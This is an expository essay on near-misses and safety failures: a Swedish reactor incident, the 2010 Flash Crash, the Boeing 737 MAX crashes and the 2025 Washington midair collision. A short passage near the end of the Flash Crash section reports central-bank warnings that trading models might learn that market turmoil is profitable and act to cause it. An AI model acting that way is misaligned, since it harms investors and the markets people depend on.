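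The main question was whether all four generators could have failed. In Electricity Forum's *Series of mishaps casts doubt on Swedish nuclear plants*, Höglund compares the outcome to a lottery, since one generator might have worked, or none. The same electrical surge hit the same type of equipment in all four systems, so it could have disabled them all. But the two that worked may have differed from the others in some way nobody had noticed. If all four had failed, the operators would still have had some time to restore power by hand.

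Interest faded until January 2007, when an internal report by Forsmark technicians became public. The Local's *Forsmark 'does not meet nuclear safety standards'* (2007) quotes their complaint that the company's safety culture had been declining for a long time. By then SKI was acting on the warning its spokesman had played down. It put Forsmark under special supervision and, until that ended, refused to review the company's plan to run the reactor at higher power. In *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), it acknowledged that the incident had changed attitudes to the reliability of safety systems in Sweden and abroad.

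No Swedish reactor has melted down since. Höglund may have exaggerated the danger, or the repairs and closer supervision may have removed it. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but it shows that a near-miss can look as alarming as the other three without leading to a catastrophe.

A better check would include every near-miss, whether or not a disaster followed. The NRC's precursor records come close for American reactors, because its staff assess each event before anyone knows what will follow. Regulators had nothing comparable for hedge funds in 1998, which is partly why Greenspan and Born could draw different conclusions from the same failure.

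## 2010–2026: the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in a few minutes and regained most of it within half an hour. Unlike in 1998, when they had been unable to see Long-Term Capital Management's private contracts, regulators could eventually reconstruct nearly every trade, but people still disagreed about what had happened. The exchange where the steepest fall began insisted that its safeguards had worked. Regulators introduced new trading pauses within weeks, before they had established the cause. Five years later, they charged a man who traded from his parents' house in west London with contributing to the crash.

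### Futures, order books and market makers

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The E-mini is a futures contract based on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which CME Group owns. In May 2010 one contract represented about $55,000 of shares. A fund that owns shares can protect itself against a fall in their prices by selling E-minis, because the seller gains when the index drops. When news arrives, traders tend to trade the E-mini first, so its price usually moves slightly before share prices do.

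An exchange's order book lists the orders waiting at each price. If buyers want 100 contracts at 1,060 points and another 100 at 1,059, someone who sells 150 at once gets 1,060 for the first 100 and 1,059 for the other 50. When buyers want fewer contracts at each price, the same sale pushes the price down further.

Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time, and earn the small difference between the two prices. They try not to hold much for long. High-frequency traders do some of the same work with automated systems. In the E-mini market, neither group had to keep buying when prices fell.

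### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May

Worries about Greek government debt had pushed prices down all day. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager later identified as Waddell & Reed started selling 75,000 E-minis worth $4.1 billion to protect shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The staffs of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published a joint report on 30 September. They found that the same firm had made a similar sale within the previous year, using methods that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale had taken more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes this time.

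The 9% rule was dangerous because high trading volume does not always mean that many people want to buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program following it sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though nobody new wants to own them. Something like this happened on 6 May, when high-frequency traders bought from the program and soon tried to sell what they had bought, often to each other.

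| Eastern time | What happened, according to the joint report |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program started selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini fell about 3%. Traders who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares spread the fall to the stock market |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers were waiting for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number that morning. The exchange paused trading in the E-mini |
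| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed and the price soon began to recover |
| 2:40–3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini was almost back to its earlier price |

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues calculated in *The Flash Crash* (2010) that the E-mini fell 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it. The 1,050 contracts that buyers still wanted at 2:45:28 were worth about $55 million, in a market that often traded more than $200 billion a day. At its average pace, Waddell & Reed's program alone would have sold that many contracts in less than half a minute.

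Some shares traded at prices nobody believed were fair. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) describes how shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 at 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Market makers in shares had to quote prices at all times, so those who did not want to trade could post a token "stub quote", such as an offer to buy at a cent. When all the other buyers had withdrawn, ordinary customers' automatic sell orders reached the stub quotes.

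That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% above or below the last price before 2:40. The SEC initially counted 286 securities with cancelled trades. If a share had last traded at $40 before 2:40, someone who sold it for $16 got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 did not. The exchanges chose this threshold only after the trades, so nobody who bought during the crash could have known whether the purchase would stand.

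### Why CME could say its safeguards had worked

Five days after the crash, CME's executive chairman gave Congress a reassuring account of the exchange's own market. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), he said that just before the pause, several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts within about half a second, and the price dropped 12.75 points. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, usually 0.25 points, widened to 6.5.

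Those sales included two stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. Each was for 150 contracts, and the first pushed the price low enough to set off the second. CME had a safeguard against such chain reactions, called Stop Logic. If stop orders were about to move the E-mini's price by more than six points, the exchange stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds, though traders could still place, change or cancel orders. After this pause, the E-mini reopened at about 1,057 points and reached 1,097 within three minutes.

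The stock market had nothing similar. Its market-wide circuit breaker, which exchanges had introduced after the crash of October 1987, required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index at that time of day, and the Dow had fallen just under 10%. Many shares therefore kept falling for minutes after the E-mini had started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in some shares under its own rule, but orders then went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Duffy argued that this inconsistency between exchanges had worsened some of the falls.

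When the joint report came out, CME Group repeated that its markets had "functioned properly" and its controls had "operated as designed". This was largely true for the E-mini, where CME did not have to cancel any trades and no trader reported an error. But an owner of Accenture shares could point out that the fall had begun in CME's market and that the five-second pause there had not protected them. Both could therefore cite the pause, CME as proof that safeguards work and the shareholder as proof that most of the market lacked them.

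CME also thought that regulators had exaggerated the role of the big seller, Waddell & Reed. The firm's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the pause. It sold more than half of them while the price was rising. These figures are consistent with the joint report, according to which the firm sold 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the pause.

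But the seller's share of volume is a poor measure of its effect, because much of that volume came from traders passing contracts to each other. In the final version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of high-frequency traders and market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days they studied. Most of the 35,000 contracts therefore had to go to buyers who were willing to keep them, within 13 minutes and on a day when such buyers were scarce. CME was right that other traders did most of the selling in the steepest part of the fall, but many of them were reselling what they had just bought.

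It is also uncertain how much the pause contributed to the recovery. The timing is striking, and regulators and most researchers accept that the pause helped. But by Duffy's own account, several firms bought at 1,056 points, apparently just before the pause took effect.

Aldrich and colleagues proposed another possible explanation for the recovery. As the crash began, reports of trades in the biggest S&P 500 fund started to arrive late, so traders may have been looking at old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labeling these reports as late, and prices recovered almost immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they did not trust their data and returned when they knew which prices to ignore. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea tentative and thought the pause might have been necessary but not sufficient.

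The pause was also partly luck. Stop Logic responded to stop orders rather than to falling prices in general, so if the final sales had all been ordinary orders, the exchange might have kept trading with almost no buyers left.

### The argument over fast traders

In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of American financial advisers to individual investors blamed the crash on too much reliance on computers and high-frequency trading. After the joint report, Daly, a trade magazine columnist, wrote in *The Telltale Trade* that somebody owed high-frequency traders an apology, because the trouble had started with a large conventional investor.

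Kirilenko and colleagues had the best data on this question. Some of them had worked for the CFTC, and they could see which account was on each side of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They used the first three days to identify high-frequency traders and then looked at how the same accounts behaved during the crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues changed their emphasis over the years, although they always held that high-frequency traders had not started the crash. In 2011 they wrote that these traders had made it worse, and in 2014 they explained how. High-frequency traders are often quick enough to take the last few contracts at a given price just before the price moves. On a calm day this costs slower traders a little. When everyone is selling, it makes prices fall faster and market makers more reluctant to buy. In the final version, published in 2017, they stressed that high-frequency traders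 had behaved during the crash much as they had on the previous three days, while the slower market makers had changed their behaviour.

This result is open to both readings. It is reassuring that the fast traders did not panic. But if they behaved normally and still made the crash worse, the same could happen whenever a big enough seller appears.

Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to measure how much fast trading costs market makers, but the CFTC had closed its data to academics after the group published its first results. They cite a 2013 Reuters report that CME had prompted the closure. Losing access made it harder for outsiders to check the most important evidence about the crash.

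*The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) blamed the structure of the modern market more than any one seller. Market makers lose money when they trade with better-informed traders. The paper called this danger the toxicity of the order flow, and estimated it from the imbalance between buying and selling in successive blocks of trading volume. It reported that this measure, VPIN, had been rising for days and was exceptionally high in the hours before the crash. It proposed a contract based on VPIN that market makers could use to protect themselves, which would give them less reason to withdraw from the market.

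*VPIN and the Flash Crash* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2011) cast doubt on whether VPIN could have warned anyone of the crash in time. It found that VPIN reached its record only after the crash. Since January 2008, VPIN had exceeded its pre-crash level on 26 earlier days. A trader who treated that level as an alarm would have had about one a month, though some may have come on turbulent days during the financial crisis. Andersen and Bondarenko also argued that VPIN rose largely because trading was heavy, which anyone could see without it.

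Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) replied, under the same title, that their critics were confused and had tested a method they did not recommend. Andersen and Bondarenko later examined a newer version and reached conclusions similar to their earlier ones. Andersen and Bondarenko's objection is more persuasive, because a warning signal is of little use unless it outperforms the simple measures traders already have.

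### Pauses first, explanation later

Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told a Senate committee on 20 May that her agency and the exchanges were designing pauses for individual shares while they worked to understand what had gone wrong. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Chilton, of the CFTC, saw no single cause and called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would give buyers time to return.

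The SEC approved a trial of single-stock circuit breakers in June, more than three months before the joint report. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. In November the SEC banned stub quotes and told brokers to check customers' orders before sending them to an exchange.

On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement for the circuit breakers on individual shares. Its *Investor Bulletin* calls the new system "Limit Up-Limit Down". Exchanges now reject trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% above or below that average for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. At the same time the SEC lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market from a 10% fall to 7%.

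Regulators took nearly five months to reconstruct the crash, partly because each exchange kept its own records. In July 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build a single record of every order and trade in American shares and options. Firms did not begin reporting to it until 2020.

The United States never adopted a general limit on high-frequency trading. In 2015 the CFTC proposed that the most active automated traders in futures register with it and let it inspect their source code. It dropped the plan in 2020 and instead told exchanges to adopt suitable rules to prevent disruption. Some European governments went further. Germany began licensing high-frequency traders in 2013, and Italy taxed orders that traders cancelled or changed within half a second.

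Pauses were an attractive remedy because CME had just used one with apparent success, they were cheap, and no powerful group objected. Duffy asked for similar pauses in the stock market but opposed restrictions on fast traders, who provided much of CME's business. He warned that these traders might move to Europe. When the joint report appeared, Schapiro said it "reaffirms the importance" of steps the SEC had already taken (ThinkAdvisor, 2010).

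The easiest available fix therefore shaped the lesson, partly because it was a good one. A trading pause can interrupt a crash whether the cause is a careless order, a software fault or a fraud, so regulators could adopt pauses without knowing the cause. Kirilenko and colleagues also preferred short pauses to taxes or limits, because they expected fast traders to pass the cost of those measures on to slower ones. But pauses didn't settle whether markets had come to depend too much on traders who could leave at any moment, and after June 2010 fewer people had a reason to press for an answer.

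### Navinder Sarao

On 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader from Hounslow, at the request of the American government. The joint report had not mentioned him. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. Fake sell orders, for example, may lead others to lower their prices, and the spoofer can then buy at the lower price and cancel the fake orders.

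The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao had adapted ordinary trading software in 2009 to place four to six very large sell orders at once. The software kept moving the orders to keep them at least three or four price levels from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to accept them. According to the complaint, he used this method on more than 400 days over five years and made over $40 million in total from E-minis. On 6 May 2010 he ran it for more than two hours before the crash, with orders worth close to $200 million.

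Sarao's arrest gave the Flash Crash a new explanation. Fortune's headline, *U.K. trader charged with role in sparking the 2010 ‘flash crash’* (2015), is typical of how journalists retold the story. The government said more cautiously that he had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. The criminal complaint, which BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* reproduces, connected him to an imbalance the joint report had already described. By early afternoon, traders had offered to sell more than twice as many E-minis as others had offered to buy.

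Many researchers doubted that Sarao had mattered much. Aldrich and colleagues examined every change to the E-mini order book, timed to the millisecond. On the days they studied, imbalances far from the current price, where Sarao had placed his orders, had little or no effect on what happened next. A simulation showed that the Waddell & Reed sale, in an already nervous market, was enough to cause such a crash. Aldrich and colleagues called it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused it. According to UC Santa Cruz (2016), where two of them taught, this conclusion drew the most attention.

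The timing of Sarao's orders complicates the case both for and against blaming him for the crash. According to Hedgeweek, a court order put his orders at 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. If his fake orders had been holding the price down, removing them should have helped it recover. But they might have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, and those buyers would not necessarily have returned within a minute. Aldrich and colleagues admitted they could not rule out that some trading programs had reacted to his orders and driven slower traders away.

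Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. The CFTC (2016) announced that he had also admitted the allegations in its own case. These admissions did not settle what caused the crash, since a defendant who wants leniency has little reason to argue about economics. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement, after prosecutors praised his help with other cases.

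Charles Perrow predicted after Three Mile Island that organisations would rather blame one person than admit that a system was fragile. But as Aldrich and colleagues pointed out, if one small trader like Sarao could cause a trillion-dollar crash, the market was alarmingly fragile. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* adds that the case against Sarao began with a whistle-blower who had studied the crash, not with the regulators' own analysis. If the CFTC was right about him, he kept spoofing for nearly five years after the crash, even though it had been studied so closely.

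### 24 August 2015

Four months after Sarao's arrest, the price bands had their first severe test. Fears about the Chinese economy had pushed prices down around the world, and American shares opened sharply lower on 24 August. The bands triggered 1,278 halts that day. According to Markets Media, an SEC commissioner cited an estimate that more than 1,000 of them, about 85%, were in exchange-traded funds.

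An exchange-traded fund owns shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange. If the fund becomes cheaper than the shares it holds, traders buy the fund and sell those shares until the gap closes. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half the shares these funds held had not started trading when the NYSE opened, because of the exchange's own safeguards against a sudden sell-off. Traders could not value the funds reliably, so many stopped buying them. Fund prices fell far below the value of their holdings, which set off the trading halts. Each halt made it harder for traders to close the gap.

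The bands prevented a repeat of the one-cent trades of 2010, and Compliance Week (2016) notes that the halts took effect as intended. But the exchanges had different rules for when to stop and restart trading, so safeguards that worked well individually interfered with each other when hundreds took effect at once, which made the disruption worse. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that an SEC study attributed part of the volatility to trading rules and opening procedures.

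The NYSE's delays cannot explain everything. The share price of a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, and that fund trades on Nasdaq, where the delays did not apply. Some investors may just have been in a hurry to sell.

The NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* presented the day as evidence of progress since 2010 and of the need for further changes. In 2016 the exchanges agreed on common procedures for restarting trading after a halt. The SEC, also concerned about markets outside its new rules, commissioned a study of how the halts had affected options and futures linked to the same shares. Its economists endorsed the preliminary findings in SEC (2017).

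The market-wide circuit breaker had an easier test in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. It stopped all trading in American shares for 15 minutes on each of four days that month. Prices kept falling for a while because investors had good reason to sell, but the chaos of 2010 and 2015 did not recur, probably in part because every exchange stopped at the same time.

### Later flash crashes and the question of AI

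Sudden crashes that quickly reverse are more common than the fame of the 2010 crash suggests. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) cites a collection of 18,520 small ones in individual shares, most of them too brief for a person to react to. Such crashes also predate high-frequency trading. The economists Cheng Gao and Bruce Mizrach found breakdowns in American share trading in every year from 1993 to 2011, and 2010 was not unusually bad.

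Larger flash crashes have also happened in markets that the 2010 reforms did not cover. In October 2014 the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds plunged and rebounded within 12 minutes, with no obvious news to explain it. In October 2016 the pound lost about 9% of its value against the dollar in early Asian trading and recovered most of it soon afterwards. CME paused trading in pound futures, and central banks that investigated found that the pause may have made matters worse. Some dealers in the currency market, which had no pause of its own, relied on futures prices to set their own and withdrew when those prices disappeared.

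Even the price bands can fail. In June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes them caused Berkshire Hathaway shares worth more than $600,000 each to trade at about $185. The NYSE cancelled the trades.

Financial authorities now worry that AI could cause larger and faster crashes. Gary Gensler chaired the CFTC when it investigated the Flash Crash and later led the SEC. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that, without new rules, AI was almost certain to cause a financial crisis within a decade, because many firms would rely on the same few models. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund advised regulators and exchanges to consider whether they needed new circuit breakers for trading by AI.

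The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gave a more detailed warning in April 2025. It said that firms using similar models might all sell at once in a crisis. It also said that models trading with little supervision could discover and exploit weaknesses in other firms' trading programs, or learn that turmoil is profitable and act to bring it about.

The first of these dangers resembles what happened between 2:41 and 2:45 on 6 May, when separate programs, each following its own instructions, together drove the price down. Waddell & Reed's program followed one simple rule, and investigators could work out afterwards how it had contributed. They may find this much harder with a model that has learned its own strategy. The second danger is closer to what Sarao did for five years, except that prosecutors could prove he intended to deceive.

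## 2018–2026: the Boeing 737 MAX and close calls in American airspace

Aviation keeps much better records of its near-misses than financial markets did at the time of the Flash Crash, but people still died in accidents that those records could have helped prevent. In October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia survived a fault in a Boeing 737 MAX, and the next morning the same aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67. Radar had recorded helicopters and airliners passing close to each other there for years. Between these accidents, American officials and investigators argued about a run of near-collisions on runways.

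### One sensor and the crew

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. The House Transportation Committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings* (2020) describe it as the twelfth version of an airliner first certified in 1967. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which tilted the tail to lower the nose when it pointed too high relative to the oncoming air.

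The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but five seconds after they released it, MCAS could start again. To stop it for good, they had to cut power to the motor that moved the tail and then move the tail by turning a wheel by hand. The pilots were the only safeguard against one bad sensor, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

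On 28 October 2018 mechanics in Bali fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX without noticing that it was wrongly calibrated. During that evening's flight to Jakarta, the control column shook continuously to warn of a stall, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain cut power to the trim motor, flew on with the column still shaking and landed safely. Bloomberg later reported that an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had worked out what was wrong.

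The captain wrote in the maintenance log that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on. He did not mention the shaking control column or the checklist he had used to regain control, so neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the next crew knew how serious the problem had been. The mechanics cleaned and tested the parts that seemed relevant and approved the aircraft to fly. Indonesian investigators later named nine factors in the crash, including the missing entries, in a list that the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces.

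The next morning MCAS pushed the nose down again. The captain countered it more than twenty times, but the crew never cut power to the stabilizer trim motor, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

### Two explanations of the Lion Air crash

People who blamed the pilots or the airline could point to the aircraft's flight the night before the crash. Fortune (2018) reported that the aircraft had been controllable and that an earlier crew had landed it safely despite the same failures. Roger Cox, a retired American investigator, asked why one crew had coped and the next had not, and why Lion Air had not repaired the fault. In a statement published by AviationNews.eu, Boeing responded to the preliminary findings by stressing that the earlier captain had used the right checklist and that nothing indicated he had recorded doing so in the log.

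Lion Air's president, Edward Sirait, told reporters that engineers had checked the aircraft and cleared it according to procedure (The Jakarta Post, 2018). Investigators counted at least six malfunctions on the aircraft since 26 October. They also said it had not been fit to fly on its second-to-last trip (BusinessLIVE, *Doomed Lion Air jet was not airworthy on penultimate flight, says report*, 2018).

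Others blamed the design. American pilots were angry that Boeing had not told them MCAS existed. In its final report, the House Transportation Committee called the argument over the crews a "blame game". It also cited a simulator test, years before the crash, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic.

Both explanations were partly true, and investigators eventually found fault with Boeing, the airline and the pilots. But the successful landing was weak evidence that crews could handle the malfunction, because one of the first two crews to face it had crashed. If 99 crews in 100 could handle it, the chance of at least one crash in those two flights would have been only about 2%.

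### Fifteen more crashes

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to tell their pilots how to respond if the nose moved down by itself. Its staff then analysed the risk and concluded on 3 December that the 737 MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct the fault. FlightGlobal reports that they assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800, so 15 crashes would mean losing one aircraft in 320. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the agency also concluded that 99 crews in 100 could follow its order and react within ten seconds.

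The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Steve Dickson, who became head of the agency in 2019, later defended this decision before Congress. According to Aerospace America, the agency believed the November order had been enough. This was partly reasonable, because pilots now knew about a danger that the Lion Air crews had not known about. But the estimate of 99 in 100 was a judgement about human behaviour, and the only real cases so far were evidence against it.

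On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board. This crew did cut power to the tail motor, the step that had saved the first Lion Air crew, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The second crash also suggests that the FAA's estimate was too low. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for thirty years, fifteen crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. Fewer than 400 aircraft were in service that winter, so the chance of a crash in the three months after the analysis would have been only about 1%.

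The second crash settled the argument in favour of changing the design. Most other countries grounded the 737 MAX within three days, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019. The agency let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they indicated a problem.

### The runway close calls of 2023

In January 2023 an airliner taxied across a runway at Kennedy airport in New York while another was taking off. In February a cargo aircraft landing at Austin, Texas, came within 100 feet of a departing passenger jet. The FAA's acting head, Billy Nolen, announced a safety review that month. In a statement, he described the time as "the safest period in aviation history" but warned against complacency.

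The agency held a safety summit on 15 March. There had already been six serious runway incursions that year. In each, an aircraft or vehicle was on a runway when it should not have been, and a collision was narrowly avoided or quite possible. Aviation Week's *U.S. Safety Incidents Trigger Broad Search Of Possible Factors* quotes Nolen asking the summit, "what do they mean?" Pete Buttigieg, the transportation secretary, called flying exceptionally safe but spoke of "an uptick in serious close calls", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. AVweb's *Safety Summit Calls For ‘Vigilance’ In Light Of Close Calls* reports that Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the absence of an accident does not mean the presence of safety.

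The FAA's data were not enough to answer Nolen's question. In a safety alert that Aviation Safety reprints, the FAA wrote that incidents had not become more common overall but that their potential severity was worrying. It counted 23 serious runway incursions in the year to September 2023, up from 16 the year before. With counts this small, a change at least that large, up or down, would happen by chance about one time in three.

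In August 2023, The New York Times reported at least 46 close calls involving airlines in July, and described exhausted controllers working long weeks at understaffed towers. The FAA responded the same day with *Close Calls and the New York Times* (2023). It said that since 2009 American carriers had flown more people than the world's population without a fatal crash, and it listed the layers of protection for passengers, including the devices in airliners that warn of nearby aircraft. The newspaper's account of strain and the FAA's account of its safety record could both be right, since a strained system may go for years without a crash.

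The summit's recommendations were sensible. They included new technology to track aircraft on the ground and, according to the FAA, broader data collection through ASIAS, a programme in which the agency and airlines pool safety records to find precursors to accidents. But leaders had concentrated on runways. Fox Business' *Buttigieg acknowledges 'more mistakes than usual' with close calls at airports* mentions a close call between two airliners on the ground at Washington's Reagan National airport shortly before the summit, but the more dangerous pattern at that airport was in the air.

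### The collision over Washington

Helicopters flying past Reagan National used Route 4, which followed the east bank of the Potomac River at no more than 200 feet. Airliners landing on runway 33, one of the shorter runways, crossed above the route. NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) calculates from the charts that a helicopter at 200 feet over the bank and an airliner on the normal glide path would be about 75 feet apart vertically. The gap would shrink if the helicopter drifted towards the middle of the river.

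In practice, pilots were supposed to keep apart through a procedure called visual separation, in which a helicopter pilot who could see an airliner could ask permission to avoid it by eye. If a controller agreed, the controller no longer had to enforce the usual minimum of 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically, and no other minimum replaced it.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a controller asked the crew of an American Airlines jet from Wichita to land on runway 33. He told the crew of an Army Black Hawk helicopter about the jet when the two aircraft were still more than six miles apart. The radio was poor, so the helicopter crew missed the word "circling", which would have told them that the jet was going to turn across their route. Their instructor said almost at once that he could see the jet. Investigators think he was probably looking at one of several other airliners lined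 up for a different runway.

One controller was watching twelve aircraft and handling both helicopters and airliners, although a colleague could have taken one of those jobs. About twenty seconds before the collision, he asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked that instruction. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 64 people on the jet and three in the helicopter. The helicopter's altimeter had probably read about 100 feet too low, so its crew believed they were below the altitude limit.

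The jet's collision-avoidance device, one of the layers the FAA had cited in 2023, announced "traffic, traffic" about twenty seconds before impact. It gave no instruction to climb because its designers had disabled such instructions below 900 feet on descent, where they would cause too many false alarms. The crew had learned not to manoeuvre on the first warning alone.

### What the records contained

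After the collision, analysts searched the records for earlier encounters between helicopters and other aircraft near Reagan National. They found most by using computers to compare radar tracks, and others in reports from pilots and controllers. The counts below come from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

| Record | Period | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 |
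| Radar: within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 |
| Radar: within 500 feet, with the helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018–February 2025 | 348 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 |
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | 1988–2024 | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 |

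The two larger radar searches overlap, and different reports may describe the same event. Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably routine, and radar cannot show whether a pilot had the other aircraft in sight. The 85 closest encounters amounted to one for about every 11,000 airline take-offs and landings.

Investigators also found that the airport looked fairly safe by one measure. Collision-avoidance systems in airliners there issued instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. The helicopters' low altitude may partly explain the difference, because many of the closest encounters would have happened below 900 feet, where the systems issued no such instructions to a descending crew.

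### Why nobody acted on the records

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, close to the site of the 2025 collision, controllers at the tower formed a working group and proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that senior FAA managers gave little explanation for not acting. The group then suggested marking dangerous spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that its charts used the term "hotspot" only for places on the ground.

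Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the investigators' full analysis of why the data had not helped. The FAA had most of the records but did not routinely add up close encounters or compare them between places. One of its systems flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport over a three-year period that ended a few months after the collision. Staff reviewed them mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision. Since visual separation had no minimum distance, a helicopter could pass very close to an airliner without breaking a rule.

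The Army knew even less, because it did not take part in ASIAS or collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Many pilots may not have known there was anything to report, because when an airliner's collision-avoidance device reacted to a helicopter without one, only the airliner's crew heard the alarm. The Army also did not know how often helicopters flew too high. Radar data showed that, on the part of Route 4 where the collision happened, 260 of 523 flights had exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

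There were also reasons not to ask for changes. Keeping helicopters further from airliners would have meant holding some helicopters in the air and sending some airliners around for another approach. In 2023 the regional control centre asked to reduce the number of arrivals, but its manager told investigators that the request went no further because it was "too political". Controllers instead learned to "just make it work", in the words of the tower's operations manager. NASA's reporting system had removed many pilots' fear of punishment in the 1970s, but it could not require anyone to give up airport capacity.

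### The findings and the law

The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. It also stopped the use of runway 33 and another short runway during certain helicopter flights. In January 2026 the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The NTSB listed the FAA first among the causes because it had placed the route too close to a landing path, failed to review it and ignored recommendations to reduce the danger. The NTSB also blamed the reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to identify the jet, the overloaded tower team, and the Army's failure to tell its pilots about altimeter errors.

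Much of the argument in Congress concerned ADS-B, a system that lets aircraft broadcast their positions. Most aircraft in busy airspace must transmit these signals, but they need not carry equipment that receives them and shows pilots nearby aircraft. The NTSB had pressed for years for wider use of this equipment. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA said it would not add ADS-B requirements. Investigators later simulated the accident and estimated that, with this equipment, the jet's crew could have had a first warning 59 seconds before impact instead of about 20.

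The House and Senate passed competing bills. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reported on 17 November 2026 that negotiators had agreed to require the receiving equipment in airliners and other civilian aircraft. They had not settled what the military must do. Congress still had to pass the bill, and Senator Ted Cruz expected it to do so before the end of the year.

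The military's exemption from broadcasting attracted a lot of attention because the Black Hawk had not been broadcasting. Its crew had switched on the right mode, but someone had set up the equipment incorrectly. Investigators concluded that the missing signal had not contributed to the accident, because the jet could not have received it and the controller could see the helicopter on radar. Requiring every aircraft to broadcast would still make the new displays more useful.

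### When safe encounters look like proof

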